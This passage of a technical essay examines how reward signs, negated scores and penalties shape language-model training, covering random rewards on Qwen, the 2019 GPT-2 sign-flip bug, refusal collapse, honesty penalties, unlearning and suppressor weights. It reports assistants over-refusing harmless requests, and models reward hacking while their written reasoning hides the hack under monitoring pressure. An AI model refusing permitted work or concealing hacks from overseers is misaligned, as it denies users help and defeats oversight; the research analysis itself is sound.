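In the results so far, the sign of the reward has predicted the outcome when errors were random. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, was trained with rewards assigned at random, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. A random reward has J = 0, so the gain should have been about zero. Training with correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points.

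Shao and colleagues report that rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label produced a gain of 24.1 points, more than random rewards did. This differs from flipping a correct verifier, which would reward every wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time, one popular wrong answer 50% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 30%. If the label is the popular wrong answer, the verifier accepts no correct answers and 62.5% of incorrect ones, so J is −0.625 and training should have made the model worse.

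(Flipping this verifier would help, but only up to a point. It would reward everything except the popular mistake, and an exact tilt would raise accuracy from 20% to at most 40%, because the other mistakes get the same reward as the correct answer.)

Part of the gain may come from a low estimate of the model's initial accuracy. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, notes that critics put that accuracy at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. With the higher figure, the gain from random rewards shrinks to about 6.5 points and the gain from correct ones to about 14, which still leaves some improvement to explain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

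Shao and colleagues attributed this effect to clipping. GRPO limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token, usually to 20% of its old value. A token with probability 0.5 hits the upper limit at 0.6, but a token with probability 0.85 would hit it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the upper limit never applies. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but clipping biases the updates toward whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason by writing code, which is correlated with correct answers on MATH-500. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Much the same habit ruined the models in the "python" experiment, where it was correlated with wrong answers.

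Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained the same model on random rewards. Accuracy often improved with clipping off and sometimes fell with it on, which is evidence against clipping as the cause of the gains. They propose that strong models gain because random rewards do less damage when most of the sampled answers are already correct. A distilled Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before its training became unstable. But their formula measures damage relative to perfect rewards. When rewards are assigned by coin toss, the average advantage of a correct answer is exactly zero, however strong the model is. Their proposal may therefore explain why strong models train more steadily, but it doesn't explain why their accuracy rises.

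A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise holds that training on spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers.

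Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, each with five or ten steps. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, with small gains that faded on the longer problems. Inverted rewards, equal to one minus the correct reward, made performance collapse quickly, as the theory predicts. This is the clearest test of negating a correct reward. Gupta and Joshi found a similar result for written answers graded against a list of criteria, where negating the criteria cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9.

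Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, though, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw them on synthetic problems too. They took two versions of the OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its main training phase and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun adding more selective and task-focused data. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers.

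| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Initial accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers, so the quality of the rewarded answers can't explain the difference. The gap between the average and the best run is also very large. Random rewards seem to push the model in a random direction, and a model with unused ability sometimes improves a lot as a result. Reporting only the best run would make random rewards look far more reliable than they are.

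In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. Even a meaningless question can apparently bring out useful habits, as long as the prompt includes an instruction to do maths. A month later, Gupta and Joshi still regarded the cause of these gains as an open question. They also note that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

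This makes a successful flip easy to misread. If a reward is a fair coin toss, one minus that reward is too, so training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the flipped reward should add the same 21 points on average. A developer who flips a suspect verifier and sees accuracy jump therefore needs two more runs from the same starting model, one on the original verdicts and one on coin tosses. If all three runs improve accuracy by similar amounts, the improvement did not depend on the verifier's sign.

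## Why does minimising a learned score end in refusals or nonsense?

Reward models learn to rank plausible answers, and their lowest scores often go to text unlike anything in their training data. Minimising such a score with no other restraint therefore tends to produce nonsense. Other scores measure something an answer can lack, such as harmful content or mistakes. Minimising one of these tends to produce refusals, because a refusal contains neither.

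### The bottom of the scale

A reward model's training data consists of comparisons between outputs that a language model wrote. The usual loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_w is the score of the preferred output and r_l is the score of the rejected one. The loss depends only on score differences between outputs in the data, so training does not directly determine the score of a string unlike any of those outputs. The model still scores such a string by extrapolating.

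The language model that Ziegler and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote continuations of 24 tokens. About 10^113 such continuations are possible, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

Reward models also extrapolate when they give very high scores, but developers who maximise a score can correct it during training. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, each time adding human judgements of what the current policy was writing. The labels therefore kept covering the policy's outputs as its scores rose. A developer who negates the finished reward model trains the policy towards low-scoring text, for which nobody has collected labels.

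Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. For one small model built on Google's Gemma, the highest-scoring answer ("LOVE") was about seven standard deviations above the mean, while the lowest-scoring was only about three below it.

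Kwa and colleagues' histogram of Starling scores had the opposite skew, with the longer tail at the bottom. This is probably because they scored a chat model's own replies, which are mostly decent, so the bad ones form the tail. The tail is at the top when scoring a whole vocabulary because good answers are rare among mostly junk.

The reward models also agreed less with people about bad things than about good ones. Christian and colleagues took rankings from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons between things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement was 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. Both figures are low, and the website's users are not a representative sample. Still, agreement of 0.08 gives optimisation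 very little guidance. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models placed it substantially higher.

The lowest-scoring tokens varied greatly between models. In the Gemma-based model they were mainly slurs, profanities and words for violence. In a Llama-based model from the same developer they were mainly scraps of computer code, such as ".assertFalse". Both models gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, possibly because those words appear so often in rejected training examples. Negating the score would push a policy towards abuse with the Gemma-based model and towards broken code with the Llama-based one.

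With longer answers, even that difference fades. An automated search swapped tokens to raise or lower the score. The lowest-scoring three-token answer it found for the Gemma-based model was made of code fragments and scored −12.6, well below the lowest-scoring single word at −9.6. A longer search that started from a list of pleasant words, including "love", "wonder" and "bliss", ended with a string of code fragments scoring about −16.

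A low score does not mean "the opposite of a good answer", so negating the score for "What is the best thing ever?" does not produce an answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" When Christian and colleagues asked both questions, many tokens scored badly on both, and the searches for low scores ended in fragments of code at around −16 in each case.

### The sign flip of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. While tidying the code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a reversed reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model kept writing natural English but made it as negative as possible. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings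 to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

Reversing the KL penalty sounds as if it should have made the text less natural. The reported result makes sense if the two reversals cancelled. The training reward for an output was

R = r − c·log(π/p)

with c positive. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term is the KL penalty. Reversing R as a whole gives −r + c·log(π/p), which rewards low scores and also rewards straying from the reference policy. That second reward can be enormous. The least likely 24-token continuation has a probability of at most 1 in 10^113, so a policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of at least 260. The sentiment runs aimed for a divergence of 10. An optimiser that can collect a bonus of this size will write nonsense.

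If the penalty's own sign flips as well, the result is

−(r + c·log(π/p)) = −r − c·log(π/p)

The penalty term again acts as a penalty, and only the proxy has changed sign. This is the negated proxy from the earlier sections, with β = −1/c.

The labelling instructions explain why the outcome was so specific. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to treat explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even when its attitude was positive, so the reward model had information about one kind of very bad text. The reference policy had been trained on a large collection of novels and presumably wrote such text sometimes. Explicit continuations scored low and were reasonably likely under the reference policy, while gibberish was very unlikely.

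The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggested copying the cord that stops the production line in a Toyota factory, so that any labeller could halt training. A labeller would have spotted the problem from one glance at the outputs, even if the training curves looked normal.

### What a KL penalty prevents

A KL penalty discourages text that is improbable under the reference policy. If a kind of output has total probability P under the reference policy, a policy that produces only that kind, in the original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/P). With a divergence of 10 nats, a policy can therefore switch entirely to any kind of text that makes up more than about one in 22,000 of the reference policy's outputs. Random strings of tokens are far less probable than that, so the penalty rules them out, but it still allows fluent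 text that is rude, obscene or useless.

How far the policy can shift toward low-scoring replies depends on the weight given to the score. Suppose ordinary replies score 0. Abusive replies score −3, and the reference policy produces one in every 10,000 replies. Code debris scores −12, and its probability under the reference policy is e^(−150), or about 1 in 10^65. With a negative weight β, the odds of abuse against an ordinary reply are about exp(3|β| − 9.2), and the odds of debris are about exp(12|β| − 150).

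- Down to β = −3, ordinary replies remain the most common.
- Between about −3 and −16, the policy is mostly abusive.
- Beyond about −16, it writes code debris.

In the earlier example, the assistant that rarely refuses had only one bad ending. Here, a stronger KL penalty makes the policy end in refusals instead of nonsense, and only a much stronger one prevents both.

Removing the penalty can produce nonsense even when the score is maximised. When Ziegler and colleagues maximised a positive-sentiment score without a penalty, a typical continuation began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" In their main experiments, they asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the learned score did not fully measure coherence.

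The KL penalty also doesn't stop a policy from cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs on open models in which reward hacking was common. With a KL penalty, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One plausible explanation is that the reasoning contains far more tokens than the hack, so keeping the reasoning close to the reference policy's avoids most of the divergence, and the hack itself adds little. The penalty did have some benefit, since the models showed more misaligned behaviour elsewhere without it.

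### Refusals

Suppose the score measures harm and training minimises it. Harm can't fall below zero, and a refusal scores zero on every prompt, so a safe and useful answer can't score better. In practice it scores slightly worse, because learned harm estimates are uncertain for any detailed answer on a sensitive subject and quite certain for "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Strong optimisation magnifies this small gap. If a good answer has an estimated harm of 0.1 and a refusal has 0, a weight of −50 multiplies the odds of refusing rather than answering by e^5, or about 150. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because refusals are fluent and already fairly common in an assistant's ordinary output.

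Bai and colleagues at Anthropic encountered this problem in 2022, when they trained an early assistant to be helpful and harmless. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful of two replies, and training then favoured the other one. Some of the resulting assistants responded to any remotely sensitive remark by recommending professional help. The researchers thought a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very highly on the provocative prompts. Their labels covered harmful text unusually well but contained little information about what a good answer to a difficult question looks like.

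Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*. They trained two models on a learned safety score, using ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, then rated their answers with a separate learned score for usefulness. MT-Bench is a general test of conversation and instruction-following.

| Model | Usefulness before | Usefulness after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
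|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | −3.45 | −9.57 | 5.59 | 5.09 |
| Llama2-7B | −2.65 | −12.23 | 5.81 | 5.23 |

Both models had begun refusing. The standard deviation of usefulness scores also fell, from 3.49 to 1.25 for the larger model, as one would expect when most answers are similar apologies. MT-Bench scores fell much less, which suggests that the damage was worst on the safety prompts.

The refusals improved safety only modestly. When GPT-4 compared the larger model's answers with that model's answers from before training, it preferred the new ones on safety 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues reached 81% by training a second model to rewrite rejected answers into preferred ones, then rewarding the assistant's tokens where they matched the rewrite and penalising them where they differed. Usefulness fell only to −4.03. A single harm score marks an answer as bad, and refusing is the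 easiest response to that, whereas the rewriting model also supplies a better answer.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues at Peking University published in 2023, still measures harm with a single learned score, called the cost, but does not minimise it. Training instead maximises a separate learned score for helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Once the average cost is comfortably below the limit, training puts less weight on reducing it, and the policy no longer gains from refusals that give up helpfulness for a little extra safety. Refusing may still be the only way to meet the limit if it is very strict, or if every answer on some subject is scored as dangerous.

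Whether minimising a learned score produces refusals or nonsense therefore depends on what the score measures. A short, fluent refusal contains no harm or error, so it scores low on measures of either. A general quality score has no natural lowest point, because an output can lack quality in countless ways, so its minimum is usually some string that nobody ever labelled. A KL penalty can blur this distinction. Zhou and colleagues' usefulness score evidently rates refusals very low, and refusals are far more probable than stray code fragments. Negating that score under a firm KL penalty might well produce refusals too, though nonsense may score even lower.

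### Penalties for wrong answers

Developers who want fewer confident mistakes can deduct points for them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −k, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that answers correctly with probability p expects p − k(1 − p) from answering, so declining pays better whenever

p < k/(1 + k)

With k = 1 the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. With k = 3 it needs to be 75% sure.

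This rule would be sensible if training could adjust the model's behaviour on each question separately, because the model would answer what it knows and decline the rest. Training can't do that, and *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens instead. Its reward is b for "I don't know", r for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is equivalent to an error penalty. Adding k to every reward in the scheme above gives 1 + k for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and k for declining, and adding a constant makes no difference to GRPO.

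By their analysis, the model should keep answering if pr/b is above 1, where p is now its overall accuracy when it answers. They tested this on school maths problems with a small Qwen model whose accuracy was 70.1%, and counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the test problems. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, and every run did when the ratio was low enough. For this model, the threshold corresponds to an error penalty of k = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. A developer who deducted three points for each mistake could therefore expect a model that was right 70% of the time to stop answering nearly all questions, including easy ones.

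Getting out again is difficult, as it is after training on a verifier with negative J. If h is the probability of answering a question, the average push towards answering in a group of n outputs is

(n − 1)·h(1 − h)·(pr − b)

This push is 25 times weaker at h = 1% than at h = 50%, so a collapsed model recovers slowly even after a developer cuts the penalty.

Accuracy can also improve during training, so the race in the paper's title is whether the model becomes accurate enough before it stops trying. If it does, pr/b rises above 1 and answering earns more than the safe option. Bottman and Oblomkov demonstrated this mainly on a logic task, where the safe option was an unproved claim instead of "I don't know". Just below the threshold, some runs recovered when a checker rewarded valid answers. When a lottery gave rewards at the same average rate regardless of validity, every run collapsed,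 because improving did not increase the reward.

This suggests training under a mild penalty first and making it harsher once accuracy has risen. On a harder version of the logic task, a model trained in this order still gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time in three runs. When the same model was trained under the harsh penalty from the start, that rate fell to between 4% and 15%, and reached at most 47% by the end.

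They also found a limit in the other direction. In a third task, models judged whether a program was correct, and received a reward r for showing that a program had a bug. When this reward was too large (pr/b = 3), two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Rewarding the models for correctly identifying buggy programs had led them to judge correct programs as buggy too. Similarly, rewarding an assistant for refusing dangerous requests could plausibly make it refuse harmless requests that resemble them.

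### Unlearning by reversing the loss

Developers sometimes want a trained model to forget something, such as a private document. The simplest method is to reverse the training loss. Training normally lowers −log π(y|x) for each text y in the data, which makes y more likely, so developers instead raise this quantity for the text the model should forget.

Ordinary training lowers a loss that can't go below zero, while reversed training raises the same loss, which has no upper limit. For a single token with probability q, each update changes the token's raw score in proportion to 1 − q. In ordinary training, the updates shrink as q approaches one and the model learns the token. Reversed training instead makes its largest updates as q approaches zero, when there is nothing left to forget. The average update is smaller in reinforcement learning with a negative reward, because the policy has to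 produce a token before it can be penalised for it. That average is proportional to q(1 − q), so it shrinks as q approaches either zero or one.

The reversed loss keeps changing the parameters without end, which does harm because the same parameters produce all of the model's text. It also doesn't specify what to write in place of the forgotten text. If training continues for long, the model forgets the document and then loses its ability to write sensibly about anything.

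Zhang, Lin, Bai and Mei proposed negative preference optimisation in 2024 to slow this down. It multiplies each reversed update by

2s^a/(1 + s^a)

where s is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the reference policy, and a is a positive constant. The factor starts at 1, so the first update is the same as plain reversal. With a = 0.1, it has dropped to 0.4 when the text is a million times less likely than before, and to 0.02 when it is 10^20 times less likely. (Ratios of this size are less extreme than they look, since the probability of a long text is a product over hundreds of tokens.) The paper proves, for a simplified model, that the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower than under plain reversal. On a benchmark of facts about invented authors, the method gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the training data, whereas earlier methods struggled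 with a tenth. The drift is slower, but it has not gone away, and in practice developers usually also train on text that the model should keep.

### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

A model can minimise a penalty on the signs of a fault by no longer showing them, even if the fault remains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

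## When does a proxy earn a negative weight alongside other scores?

A proxy earns a negative weight alongside a better score when it shares that score's errors and adds little information of its own. Subtracting it then removes more error than information. This can happen even when the proxy agrees with the goal and negating it alone would do harm.

Psychologists selecting pilots around the time of the Second World War found that written tests of mechanical skill predicted flying ability but also favoured candidates who read well. A test of verbal ability didn't predict flying ability, yet subtracting some of the verbal score from the mechanical score improved the prediction because it removed the good readers' advantage. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), Paul Horst noticed in 1941 that such variables can improve predictions, and named them suppressors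 because they suppress irrelevant variation in other predictors.

### A judge and a style score

Suppose an assistant has two candidate answers to each question, one right and one wrong, and gives the one with the higher total of two scores. The first score comes from a judge, a model that rates correctness but also rates polished writing higher. The second, a style score, measures polish. Polished answers are right a little more often than clumsy ones, so the style score correlates positively with correctness.

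For each question, let L₁ be the judge's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, and let L₂ be the same difference in style. With weights ω₁ and ω₂, the assistant answers correctly when Z = ω₁L₁ + ω₂L₂ is above zero. Wang and colleagues assume that, across questions, these differences have a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. Z is then normal too, with mean ω·μ and variance ωᵀΣω, so

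accuracy = Φ(ω·μ / √(ωᵀΣω))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Doubling both weights changes nothing, so only their ratio matters. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the fraction to zero gives

μ/(ω·μ) = Σω/(ωᵀΣω)

Σω must therefore be proportional to μ, and the best weights are

ω = cΣ⁻¹μ, for any c > 0

These weights give an accuracy of Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)). Wang and colleagues show that the same weights are best for the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails.

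Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two differences and ρ the correlation between them. (In earlier sections, ρ was the correlation between a proxy and the true reward.) Leaving out a positive factor that both weights share, inverting Σ gives

ω₁ = (μ₁/σ₁ − ρμ₂/σ₂)/σ₁

ω₂ = (μ₂/σ₂ − ρμ₁/σ₁)/σ₂

The ratio μ/σ measures how reliably a score alone picks the right answer. The style score gets a negative weight when its ratio is less than ρ times the judge's.

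With μ = (1, 0.3), variances of 1 and ρ = 0.6, the style score's ratio is 0.3. Its weight is negative because this ratio is below ρ, and the best weights are about (1.28, −0.47).

| Rule for choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Style score | 61.8% |
| Negated style score | 38.2% |
| Judge | 84.1% |
| Judge + style score | 76.6% |
| Judge − style score | 78.3% |
| Judge − 0.37 × style score | 85.7% |

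The best rule lowers the mean of the judge's difference from 1 to 0.89, but lowers its standard deviation more, from 1 to 0.83. Subtracting more of the style score eventually removes more information than error, and the benefit is gone once the multiple reaches 0.66. With very large multiples, the assistant is in effect using the negated style score alone.

For scores with variances of 1, the quantity under the square root, μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, equals

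μ₁² + (μ₂ − ρμ₁)²/(1 − ρ²)

The last term is the style score's contribution. It depends on a squared difference, so the best rule may add or subtract the style score. If the score were uncorrelated with the judge, the best rule would add it and reach 85.2% accuracy. At ρ = 0.3, its best weight is zero. At ρ = 0.9, subtracting it raises accuracy to 95.6%.

A suppressor can raise accuracy more than another good score can. Wang and colleagues also calculate the accuracy of averaging m equally good scores that are all correlated with one another. If each is as good as the judge and every correlation is 0.6, ten of them reach 89.4%. Adding more can't raise accuracy above 90.2%, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the scores share. Subtracting a single score with μ₂ = 0 and the same correlation of 0.6 from the judge alone also gives 89.4%, the same improvement as adding nine more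 scores as good as the judge.

### Subtraction and the KL budget

Combining scores doesn't change the earlier rule that a small negative weight on a lone proxy helps only if the proxy's covariance with the true reward is negative. But a combination can increase the true reward more for the same movement away from the reference policy.

If the true reward g and the scores r₁ and r₂ are jointly normal under the reference policy p, tilting p by exp(ω₁r₁ + ω₂r₂) changes the average true reward by ω₁Cov(g, r₁) + ω₂Cov(g, r₂). The KL divergence from p is ωᵀΣω/2, where Σ is now the covariance matrix of r₁ and r₂. If r₂ has a positive covariance with g, subtracting it lowers the average true reward. But it can also lower the KL divergence, which lets a developer scale up both weights without exceeding the original divergence.

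Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, give an example of suppression in regression. Two predictors correlate at 0.44 and 0.10 with an outcome and at 0.60 with each other. The best weights for predicting the outcome are 0.59 and −0.26. If we treat the outcome as the intended reward and the predictors as proxy rewards, all with standard deviations of 1, the second proxy gets a negative weight even though it correlates positively with the intended reward.

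| Weights on r₁ and r₂ | Gain in g (standard deviations) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 1 and −0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 1.22 and −0.53 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Subtracting r₂ reduces the gain by only a tenth but the KL divergence by a third. Scaling both weights up by 22% then restores the original KL divergence and gives a higher true reward than r₁ alone achieves at that divergence. For a given KL divergence, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the vector of covariances with g, which is the earlier formula with covariances in place of means. If KL divergence didn't matter, a score with a positive covariance would never need a negative weight in this setting.

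Correlated scores don't usually get negative weights. If r₂'s correlation with the outcome were 0.33 instead of 0.10, the weights would be 0.38 and 0.10, both positive. Nickerson and Brown call this case redundancy and say it is the most common. A predictor that correlates positively with the outcome gets a negative weight only if the correlation between the two predictors exceeds the ratio of their correlations with the outcome. With r₂'s original correlation of 0.10, that ratio is 0.10/0.44, or 0.23.

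They also prove that, for yes-or-no variables, this reversal is the strong form of Simpson's paradox. In one comparison, a less invasive treatment for kidney stones succeeded more often than open surgery overall (83% against 78%), but less often for both small stones and large stones. The earlier table of easy and hard questions shows the same kind of reversal.

### Four language models on school maths

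Wang and colleagues tried weighted combinations of scores from four small language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One model wrote up to 200 answers to each question. All four then scored every answer by its average log-probability per token, so that long answers would not score lower just for being long. They fitted the weights on 200 calibration questions, using gradient ascent to raise the expected share of correct answers, and tested them on the other 1,119 questions.

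Three of the four sets of fitted weights contain at least one negative number.

| Model that wrote the answers | Weight on Gemma-3-1B | Weight on Qwen2-1.5B | Weight on Qwen3-0.6B | Weight on Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.04 | 2.55 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | −9.44 | −2.36 | 1.94 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −3.55 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.65 | 6.81 | 6.12 | 8.82 |

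The next table gives accuracy on the test questions, averaged over different numbers of candidate answers. The best-of-n column shows the best result from choosing answers by a single model's score or by the unweighted sum of all four. The last three columns show the results of choosing the answer with the highest weighted score.

| Model that wrote the answers | One random answer | Best-of-n | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Σ⁻¹μ weights |
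|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 55.5% | 62.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 83.7% |

When one of the three weaker models wrote the answers, the fitted weights beat the best simple rule by 1.4 to 3.4 points. When Phi-3.5 wrote them, there was nothing to gain. Most of the improvement over a random answer came without any negative weight, and the researchers did not rerun this experiment with the weights held at zero or above. The negative weights may therefore account for only part of those last few points. (Their separate test on multiple-choice science questions did include such a comparison.)

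The last column gives results for weights calculated directly from the formula. For every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same calibration question, Wang and colleagues calculated the difference in each model's score, then estimated μ and Σ from those differences. The resulting weights performed within about a point of the fitted weights for Qwen3 and Phi-3.5, and within about three points for Qwen2. For Gemma-3, they did no better than picking an answer at random.

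The likely cause is an ill-conditioned covariance matrix. The condition number, which is the ratio of a matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, limits how much inverting the matrix can magnify errors in the estimates. It was 4,257 for Gemma-3 and between 42 and 95 for the other three models. A number that large arises when scores nearly duplicate one another or vary on very different scales. For two scores with equal variance, it would mean a correlation of 0.9995. If both scores have a mean of 1, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5, but if one mean is 0.999, they become 1.5 and −0.5. 200 questions are too few to measure a mean that precisely, so the sign of such a weight can be an accident of sampling.

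Wang and colleagues also tried weights of μᵢ/σᵢ², which ignore the correlations between scores and so can be negative only if a score actually favours wrong answers. These weights did better than the full formula on Gemma-3's answers (47.1%) but worse on Qwen2's (57.2%), where cancelling shared errors was apparently worth several points.

### Why a negative weight doesn't mean anti-aligned

The signs of Gemma-3's and Qwen2's weights change depending on which model writes the answers, so the weights don't measure a fixed property of either model. Gemma-3's weight of −9.44, for example, becomes +4.65 when Phi-3.5 writes the answers. The negative weight therefore doesn't show that Gemma-3 prefers wrong answers. Gemma-3 also answers 44% of the questions correctly by itself, on problems where a random guess would almost never be right.

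The weights on a model's scores for its own answers need to be interpreted differently, because those answers already reflect the model's preferences. In the theory, a weight of 1 leaves the model's influence unchanged and a weight of 0 cancels it. Gemma-3's weight of −0.04 in the first row therefore nearly cancels its influence and is far from inverting it, despite the minus sign.

Neuroscientists have made the same mistake with brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Giving the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1 subtracts the heartbeat and recovers the brain signal exactly. Anyone who took a large weight as a sign of brain activity would wrongly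 infer activity at the second sensor, and Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who did so might cut the wrong tissue.

Such a weight can be positive or negative. In another of their examples, a channel with no information about the condition of interest gets a positive weight twice as large as the informative channel's, because the errors in the two channels are negatively correlated. Using both channels raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92.

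Common explanation tools don't reliably detect this. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out what a range of popular methods would report for a simple two-feature classifier. Most give some importance to a feature statistically independent of the answer.

To correct for this, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix. Since the best weights satisfy Σω = cμ, this recovers the relative sizes and signs of the means. For Gemma-3, the relevant figure is its average score for correct answers minus its average for incorrect ones. The model's score is anti-aligned on those answers if this difference is negative, and a suppressor if the difference is positive but the weight is negative. The paper's tables list the weights but not these averages.

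### Subtracting length and style

Reward models often score long answers too highly. The simplest correction is to subtract a multiple of length from the score, but the right multiple isn't obvious, because longer answers can be better.

Suppose quality and length each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.3, and the reward model's score is their sum. The score's correlation with quality is 0.81. Subtracting length once leaves exactly quality. A developer who doesn't know this formula might instead regress the score on length and subtract the fitted trend. The fitted slope is 1.3 rather than 1 because quality itself rises by an average of 0.3 per unit of length. The corrected score is therefore quality minus 0.3 times length. Its correlation with quality is 0.95, well above 0.81, but it undervalues answers that are long for good reasons.

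Huang, Qiu and colleagues used a flexible version of this method in 2024. They estimated the average reward at each length from nearby examples and subtracted it, without retraining. Across 33 reward models, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose by an average of 3.1 points. In the same year, Chen, Zhu and colleagues published ODIN, which separates length from the rest of the reward during training. A reward model produces two scores from the same internal features, one trained to correlate with length and the other trained not to. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the other score, which has almost no correlation with length.

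Style should be treated the same way. The website now called LMArena ranks chatbots by users' votes on pairs of answers. In 2024 its operators added length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the regression behind the rankings, so that models would no longer get credit for them. GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy penalty, described at the beginning, is another example of a negative weight used alongside other scores.

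### A weight that changes sign during training

Developers can also have a weight adjusted automatically. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured the overlap in wording with a human reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The paper used an average of several other measures of text quality and diversity as a stand-in for the true reward. Maximising either reward alone raised this average up to a turning point, which the paper calls a proxy point, and then lowered it.

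Their best method treats the proxy point as a target to hit. The policy stays as close as it can to the original model, subject to each reward's average v being equal to its target t. A variable ξ controls each reward's weight and follows the rule

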